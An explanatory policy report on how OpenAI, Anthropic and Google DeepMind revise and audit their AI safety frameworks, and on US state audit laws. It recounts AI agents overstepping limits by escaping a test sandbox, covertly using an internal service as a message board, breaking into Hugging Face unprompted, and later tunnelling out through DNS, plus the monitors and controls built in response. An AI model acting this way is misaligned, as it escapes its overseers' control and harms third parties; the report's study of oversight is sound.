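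METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. The margin is small enough that a modest measurement error could change the answer.

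On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Techkoll later reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, presumably the determination it disclosed to investors.

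The determination does not by itself make outside review compulsory, because the duty applies only to a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model. If Anthropic bases its determination entirely on models it has not built yet, it can argue that no current model is highly capable. The opposing argument is that it would be odd for the company to meet the threshold without having a highly capable model, since the policy says the threshold is "intended to reflect" the definition of such models.

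The other condition, significant redaction, would be easier to establish. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material includes forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its determination on its expectations for future models. If the next Risk Report omits the forecasts, outsiders will have little basis for judging whether the company is right.

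The narrower rule, with its two conditions, probably applies, although another passage in the policy seems to promise a review regardless of redactions. In a table of its plans for this threshold, Anthropic says it will publish Risk Reports on its security, monitoring, alignment and red-teaming work, subject to review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outside party. However, according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and adds no new ones.

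Anthropic has said it is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will be the first to which the duty could apply after the determination. The Trust can request a review of any section without waiting for Anthropic to settle the definition. It could start with the biological weapons section, which none of METR's three reviews covers, and ask the reviewers to confirm for themselves that the filters run on every route.

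## Framework revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tightened its safety rules in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. Google DeepMind revised its framework twice in 2025 and cited no incident either time.

### OpenAI's yearly review

OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed 16 months later. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so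 OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

OpenAI commits to reviewing its framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". It does not promise to check at the same time whether it has followed the framework, or to publish the review's result. A review was due by April 2026, but if it left the text unchanged, outsiders had no way of knowing that it had taken place.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, does most of the reviewing. It oversees how staff design and follow the framework, assesses each new model, and makes recommendations on proposed changes to the text. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI finds lapses largely through concerns that employees raise, so, like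 Anthropic, it has difficulty with lapses that nobody notices.

OpenAI said it revised its framework in 2025 because it expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon. Its earlier models, it said, had been too weak to cause such harm even without safeguards. It therefore dropped what it called the "flawed approach" of repeating ability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, and decided to measure each safeguard separately. It also gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring continuous red-teaming.

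Public attention focused on another change, which allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily (Fortune, 2025).

### How OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient

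For each way a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, a method to measure how well each one works, and a minimum result. They put the evidence in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any limitations. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards.

The suggested tests of effectiveness include measuring how much effort red-teamers need to get past a filter and how quickly staff block a newly discovered attack method. For a model that might itself misbehave, OpenAI also suggests training a hostile agent to see whether the monitors catch it. If OpenAI has reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient, much as an airline must send an ineffective safeguard back to risk management.

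The weakness is that it is unclear when these rules apply. OpenAI's framework covers "deployments", including significant agents that only its staff use. For a model with High hacking ability, it requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". It is not obvious whether an experiment on an unreleased research model counts as deployment.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for regulators, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for an assessment at least every 12 months, counted from the dates on which California's law and the EU Code took effect. If that means August 2025 for the Code, the first European assessment was due by August 2026, just after the July break-in. OpenAI must write a remediation plan for any lapse it identifies under the Code, and publish the reasons for material changes within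 30 days. Its legal department oversees updates, and legal and compliance reviews check adherence.

### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its framework calls for such tests to use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would find a way round the refusals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company had reduced safeguards so that it could test the models fully. The procedure was sensible, but it also put models that were good at hacking and rarely refused requests inside OpenAI's own network, where safety depended on keeping them isolated.

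日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises OpenAI's account of how the isolation failed. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components and used it as a message board. They reached the internet through the same service, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

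OpenAI had a monitoring system, but it was not running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models that staff used in their work and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

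OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The paper does not describe the tests, and the conclusion is convenient for a company that sells those products. If the conclusion is correct, OpenAI already had effective safeguards but had not used them where they were needed, as with Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms.

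A compliance review in June might well have found nothing wrong. OpenAI could have shown a reviewer that it isolated its models, as its document for regulators stated: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and restricted egress limits how programs inside it can send data out.) If the reviewer had accepted that an experiment was not a large-scale deployment, the missing monitoring would not have been a lapse either.

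In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned in general terms that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. But it linked that danger to models' ability to work independently for long periods, which it studied as a research topic without setting specific thresholds for it. Outside graders missed this weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in the month of the break-in, ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment because of its broad range of evaluations and work with external testers.

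### August: a pause, a rewrite and a new threshold

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its most advanced models on research computers immediately after the incident, wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then decided case by case what could resume. It revised its rules after imposing the pause.

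Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned run and rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. That is plausible, since Astra was not involved in the break-in and would have forced a revision anyway.

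The new monitoring required more resources than any other change, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring covers training and evaluation with tools for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

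The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A compliance reviewer would need to know when OpenAI specified that standard and what work on Astra continued before then, but the August post gives only part of this information. According to the post, OpenAI had defined stricter requirements "over the subsequent weeks" and started to apply them. Some Astra work met them, and a significant number of tasks remained paused. OpenAI could reply that Astra was only a suspected Critical model until 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the rating.

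OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days after confirming the rating. It had applied the April 2025 thresholds. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not committed to the update. But it could have written the Critical rules calmly during the scheduled review, and instead it worked them out in a few weeks with a finished model waiting for release.

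Who was available to do this work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What OpenAI tested before releasing Astra

OpenAI based a test on the July incident, using the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation in which the agents had escaped. It planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

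This is useful evidence because the test reproduces the circumstances of a real failure and the older model failed it often. The result of zero attempts is harder to interpret because OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. After 30 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be about 10%, and after 3,000 it would be unlikely to exceed 0.1%. The test also measured how the model behaves when nothing restrains it, so it could not show whether the isolation or the monitoring would work.

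In a test of misuse by people, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account checks around the model should stop some of the requests it doesn't refuse.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI itself had set the conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them.

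### The escape of 20 September

The new safeguards faced an unplanned test 23 days later. An agent on an information-search training task found a weakness in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours.

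The isolation failed again, so OpenAI's correction after July was incomplete. The monitoring worked this time. In July it was not running on the model that escaped, and this difference is the best available evidence that one of the August changes reduced the risk. Staff responded slowly. If the alert was of the highest priority, the August rule gave them 30 minutes to clear it or pause the work, and they took about five times as long.

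Safety drills can measure this kind of delay before an emergency happens. A manager could trigger a false alarm on a Sunday night and time how long the staff on duty take to stop the run. OpenAI gave drills lower priority in 2025 because it thought continuous red-teaming was a more durable approach, but red-teaming a sandbox doesn't test the people who have to respond when it fails.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. It then added blocks at two independent layers of its network. In October, METR published an outside test that found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI widened the monitoring's coverage.

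### Reviews before each wider use

During the September pause, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

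OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, models stay in isolated environments without internet access. In internal deployment, staff use them for real work, and the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. In external deployment, OpenAI releases them to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

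Before using a model internally, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. One test replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, and the most capable models also undergo outside testing. A review could use this evidence to test the safeguards, but managers could also use the review only to confirm that a document exists. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, so it might not review every one.

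The changes since July differ in how much they can reveal about whether safeguards work.

| Change | Made public | Kind | What it can reveal or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test of the July product safeguards | 1 September | Test | Whether existing safeguards would have stopped the break-in |
| Planted targets in hacking tests | 1 September | Test | Whether a model tries to break out when tempted |
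| Teams of OpenAI's strongest models attacking its sandboxes | 18 November | Test | Whether the isolation holds, repeatedly |
| Monitoring of training runs and evaluations with tools | 18 August | Safeguard | Detects an escape in places that nobody was watching in July |
| Central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds | 18 November | Safeguard | Shortens an escape once someone orders a halt |
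| Internal process for reporting safety problems | 16 September | Procedure | Brings problems that staff notice to managers |
| Safety documentation before training continues | 28 September | Procedure | Depends on the evidence in the document |
| Safety review between stages | 18 November | Procedure | Depends on which tests the reviewers ask for |

The Control Room, a central control, acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If the Control Room fails, the models' output stops. The Control Room might not have saved much time in September, because staff may have spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. Another change addresses that delay by automatically stopping a job if monitoring detects that a model in the research stage has reached the internet.

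OpenAI disclosed six further incidents along with the reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Unlike Boeing's reporting system, the process lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree about publishing it. OpenAI also says it will look for misbehaviour by its models without waiting for an employee to report it.

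*Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's practices and is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its rules for safety documentation. Anyone checking in November whether OpenAI had kept its promises therefore had to gather them from the 2025 framework, the document for regulators and several posts on its website. A single document with a version number would make it much harder for a promise to disappear unnoticed.

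### How far OpenAI has a duty to correct

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive has powers similar to those of an airline's accountable executive, including the final decision on releases and responsibility for resources. OpenAI's duty to correct substandard performance is weaker than an airline's. It promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for substantiated breaches of its framework, but promises only a review if a safeguard does not work as expected. After the review, the chief executive can accept the remaining risk.

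In 2026 OpenAI did more than its framework's general promise to review safeguards required. It stopped research work within days of the July incident, accepted what it called "great cost and delays", and changed its computer systems. Boeing, by contrast, kept building aircraft while its staff worked on an assessment of removals, and mostly sent reminders. Because the framework did not oblige OpenAI to respond as it did, a chief executive under more commercial pressure could decide differently next time.

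An airline also uses its safety objectives to judge whether its performance is substandard. OpenAI has published two figures that could serve as objectives: the 30 minutes for an alert and the 35 seconds for a halt. It could report every quarter how often it met them in real incidents and unannounced drills, and how many times a model reached a network it should not have. If that number did not fall, OpenAI would have to conclude that its corrections were not working, however many it had made.

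### Google DeepMind's planned revisions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and called it exploratory. The company defined "critical capability levels", its version of OpenAI's thresholds, and expected to revise the framework as it learned from using it. New versions followed in February and September 2025, each within nine months of the last. The September version provides for an update at least once a year, and sooner if Google DeepMind has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is not following it. These conditions resemble those in the EU Code.

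| Version | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First thresholds, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | To prepare for severe risks before models posed them |
| February 2025 | Recommended security levels for particular thresholds; a more consistent procedure for safeguards on released models; an approach to models that deceive their developers | Research and discussions with outside experts since the first version |
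| September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; more on models that might resist being changed or shut down; safety case reviews before some large-scale internal uses | Lessons from applying the earlier versions, and developing good practice |

Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before releasing models that had reached certain thresholds. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, because such use can also be dangerous. Fourteen months later, after its agents had broken out, OpenAI described a system of safety reviews before internal use. A company can evidently adopt such a rule without first having an accident if it uses its planned reviews to look for harm a model could do before release.

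Another advantage of planned reviews is that they can cover every risk in a framework. OpenAI's changes after July necessarily dealt mostly with hacking and escape, and they reveal little about whether its safeguards against biological weapons run everywhere they should. But a planned review rarely produces evidence as hard to dismiss as a break-in. Google DeepMind's stated reasons for its revisions included no measured failure of a safeguard, and they don't make clear how its sandboxes and monitors would have performed in OpenAI's position.

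Comparisons of published policies cannot settle this either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among the companies with capability thresholds and treats periodic updating as a common feature of such policies. METR compares excerpts of the policies, so it covers only what companies promise.

In the best-known complaint about Google's adherence to its safety commitments, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an August 2025 open letter of breaking an international commitment to openness. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without publishing full safety information at the time. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments. The dispute was about the timing of publication, so resolving it would not have shown whether the model's safeguards worked.

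## Outside audits in proposals and US state law

AI companies mostly check for themselves whether they have followed their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), by 14 researchers mostly from policy institutes and universities, sets out how an outsider could do this. The paper covers only compliance reviews, which it distinguishes from adequacy reviews. An adequacy review assesses whether a framework and "the way it is implemented" are good enough for the risks, so it covers the effectiveness of safeguards as well as their design. One of the researchers was preparing a separate paper on adequacy.

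### The case for starting with compliance

The staff who carry out a framework know whether the company follows it, but customers, governments, rival developers and often the company's own directors do not. Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, because research on auditing finds that employees work better when they expect an audit. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Evidence that competitors keep their promises could also reduce the pressure to rush, because OpenAI and Meta define some acceptable risks by comparison with what competitors have released.

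Starting with compliance is practical because the standard already exists, though Homewood and colleagues do not claim that compliance matters more than adequacy. The drawback is that the company under review wrote the standard and can relax it, as Anthropic did when it doubled its testing interval.

### Who reviews and what they see

The paper compares six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rate highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but poorly on knowledge of AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, know AI well but had never carried out a compliance review. The other candidates are consulting firms, security auditors, law firms and specialist AI auditors. Homewood and colleagues favour a Big Four firm, either alone or with evaluators as subcontractors.

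Using an accounting firm alone would be the cheapest of these arrangements, but the firm would be in much the same position as the auditors who told Hutchinson they had two days to judge operations they did not know well. It could check documents competently but would struggle to recognise a weak test of a model. Evaluation firms were small in 2025 but are growing. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

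The evidence matters as much as the reviewer. The paper sorts possible sources into four groups:

- **Structural** sources, such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements.
- **Procedural** sources, such as internal reports, system documentation and approval emails.
- **Operational** sources, such as staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs of a process.
- **Technical** sources, such as system logs, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests of live systems.

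The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms show why the choice of evidence matters. Board minutes would have revealed nothing, and system documentation would have helped only if it mentioned the setting responsible. An interview with an engineer might have raised the question of whether the filters were in place, and a test message would have answered it. A compliance review with technical evidence can therefore find a safeguard that does not work, provided the framework promises that safeguard. But Homewood and colleagues rate logs, monitoring systems and reviewers' tests as highly confidential, so companies have the most reason to withhold the most revealing evidence.

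### How a reviewer grades a promise

A reviewer can grade each promise in a framework as written, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work, and outsiders can easily match the results to the framework, but two reviewers may interpret a vague promise differently.

For more ambitious reviews, the paper instead favours a control framework. The company turns each promise into an objective and lists the specific policies or technical measures, called controls, that should achieve it. The reviewer then tests a random sample. In the paper's invented example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company releases a model. The company names two people to monitor the case, keeps an escalation procedure and a system for sorting user feedback, reviews the threats every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each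 control "yes" or "no".

All five answers could be "yes" even if the safety case is wrong. For example, a new attack could raise the share of dangerous requests that a filter misses from the 2% given in the safety case to 30%, and the two monitors could attend every meeting without finding out. A sixth control would fix this by requiring someone to attack the filter each month and compare the result with the figure in the safety case. The method can test effectiveness only if the controls include a measurement.

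The third method grades how mature a process is. The paper's example is a company's promise to forecast when its models will reach dangerous abilities. At the lowest of five levels, the company makes few forecasts or none. At the third, which is often the target, it makes them consistently and uses them in decisions. The company doesn't need measures of the forecasts' accuracy until the fourth level, so it could reach the third with inaccurate forecasts. At the fifth, a reviewer can recalculate those measures. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond a compliance review, since it requires the company to define several levels when compliance needs only one.

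### Three levels of ambition

The paper combines its answers into three approaches, and a company can mix them.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of expert |
| What evidence? | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four groups |
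| How do they grade? | Against the framework as written | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What does the company publish? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties | A summary, with detailed results for selected parties |
| What happens after a bad result? | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a broader set of key areas complies |
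| When? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give outsiders very little assurance. A company could hold the review in a quiet month, show an accounting firm its organisation charts, announce that a review had happened and continue as before whatever the result. Homewood and colleagues accept this limitation, but think a leading company could achieve either this or the middle version in its first review. They also suggest that companies could review compliance before a major release or after an incident. Employees often behave better around the time of an audit, which would be useful if the audit coincided with the riskiest work.

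The row on bad results deserves more attention than the choice of auditor. Boeing's auditors reported problems with removals for years while the factory kept building aircraft. If a company decides in advance which corrections must be finished before which releases, its managers have a reason to finish the corrections. The paper warns that managers may then rush and make inadequate fixes, so the reviewer should test each correction before the release.

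Instead of using an outside reviewer, a company could rely on internal reviews and a permanent compliance staff. Internal reviewers know the company better, but outside reviewers are more independent. The paper treats internal and outside reviews as complements, and suggests that doing an internal review first could lower the cost of the outside one.

### The costs of an outside review

Reviewers create a security risk because they learn about the systems that protect a company's models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, keeping documents in secure rooms and recording which files each reviewer opens. METR, an AI evaluator, disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in the first and probed METR's public systems in the second. METR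 believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

Reviews also take money and staff time, and because some of the cost is fixed, they would burden small developers more. Employees may withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, breaching their confidentiality agreements or producing evidence that could be used against the company in court. The paper recommends anonymous reporting and private interviews.

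A false pass may be the most dangerous result, because directors and governments would then trust a company that was not following its framework. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, especially if one developer provides much of its income. Some promises are also so vague that no company could break them. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of such promises could become "mere box-ticking exercises". The researchers suggest replacing a statement that a company "may" consult outside experts with a rule that specifies when it must.

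### Proposals and trials in 2026

METR conducted another kind of outside review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each company a private report and then published a joint one. It assessed the companies as a whole instead of waiting for a particular model's release, and it designed the exercise to be repeated. This approach suits risks that arise before release, as OpenAI's break-in did in July. But the companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose.

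Later that July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of incidents in which AI agents act against human intentions. It set out the questions investigators should answer and the access they might need. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists an article calling for third-party assessments of training runs, which audits of released products miss.

Lawmakers have focused on who should audit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government. Licensing could help prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors, since the government could withdraw the licence of a firm that passed everyone. It would not determine whether auditors test safeguards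 or read files. Virginia has enacted a law, SB 384, that directs officials to study the feasibility and effects of such a system.

### California and New York: a yearly review without an outside reviewer

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law) requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, and to "review and, as appropriate, update" it at least once per year.

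The law does not specify who carries out this review, what evidence they examine or whether they write anything down. A manager could reread the framework and decide it needs no change. If the developer does make a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". Because this provision only requires developers to describe their approach, a developer could comply with a framework that gives third parties a very limited role.

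The stronger provision prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement about its implementation of, or compliance with," the framework. A related rule covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Neither applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. If a company wrote that its filters run on every product when one product has none, it could plead an honest mistake, but it would also have to show that its belief was reasonable, which would be harder if it had never checked. The rule therefore gives companies some reason to test a safeguard before making claims about it, but an equally good reason to say less.

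An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York came closer to regulating the safeguards themselves. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat the tests. A reviewer could have used both provisions to argue that a failing filter was itself a violation.

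The legislature then replaced that text with one modelled on California's. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains neither provision. It repeats California's yearly review and ban on misleading statements but requires no outside audit. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, which is slightly more demanding than California's wording. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework and up to $3 million for each later violation.

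A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and consider further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. It could ask developers to report the results of their latest safeguard tests, though a developer might dispute whether the office has that power.

### What the Illinois auditor must test

Illinois passed the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

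The Act addresses several of the weaknesses that Homewood and colleagues identified. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. It must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to want to be rehired.

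The auditor's report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section, and explain any material deviations. It must also contain "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

Law firms describe the duty differently. Cooley (2026) sees a move towards requiring companies to show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the duty an annual compliance audit. Even Cooley's more generous reading corresponds to the "operating" grade that aviation inspectors use, one step below "effective".

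An auditor could pass a developer whose safeguards do not work, because the section does not set a level of protection that safeguards must provide. It requires the developer to have a framework that covers the same ten subjects as California's and to comply with it. For example, a framework might promise that staff will choose filters for dangerous models and review them before each release. If the auditor finds that staff did both and that all the required documents are on the website, the developer has substantially complied, even if a patient amateur can get past the filters in an afternoon.

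A determined auditor could go further. If the framework sets a maximum rate of missed requests, a filter that exceeds it is a breach. The same section bans misleading statements, so the auditor can compare the developer's published claims about its safeguards with how they perform. The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor the most room. Financial auditors normally test a sample of controls to see whether they operate, and an auditor who adopted that practice could send test messages through the filters. But the Act does not define internal controls, and another auditor could satisfy the requirement with interviews and an organisation chart.

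The Act's definitions could also lead an auditor to overlook the places where safeguards are weakest. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" it. Giving access to contractors who rate answers for training would probably fall within the exception. An auditor who examined only deployed models would probably miss platforms like the ones on which Anthropic's filters were off. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does cover risks from developing a model, so the auditor would have good grounds for including those platforms.

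The developer must publish a summary and the report within 30 days after the audit, with redactions to protect matters such as trade secrets and security. It must describe the redactions and give reasons for them as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Even if they ask for access to the report, the developer may make the same redactions.

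The Act does not expressly require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations, whereas an American airline must have processes for correcting the deficiencies it finds. The threat of a fine partly makes up for this, since a developer can owe up to $1 million for its first failure to comply with its own framework and up to $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company that the audit duty covers, with $500 million in revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine also depends on what the developer promised, so the easiest way to avoid it is to promise little. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring each framework to state how well every important safeguard should perform and how often the company will measure its performance.

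If Congress created a federal audit system, Illinois could accept compliance with it as compliance with its own Act. One condition is that the federal audits cover developers' risk assessments and incident reporting on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. The Act does not list tests of safeguards as a condition.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The evaluators who entered AI companies in late 2026 have better access than the Illinois law guarantees auditors, but no legal right to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR depends on Anthropic for its access. Other evaluators at Anthropic have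 less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside AI models.

| | Auditor under the Illinois Act | METR staff at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Legal duty from 2028 | Anthropic's decision | Agreements with OpenAI |
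| Scope | Compliance with the section on frameworks | Employee-like access for six people | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | The developer publishes the report | METR reports, and Anthropic cannot veto | Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | By the developer, on grounds set out in the Act | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

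These terms are clearly better than earlier ones. Companies had to approve METR's disclosures in the early 2026 exercise, and Anthropic could still veto METR's review of the August section on misalignment. Redaction remains a problem, as it was in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

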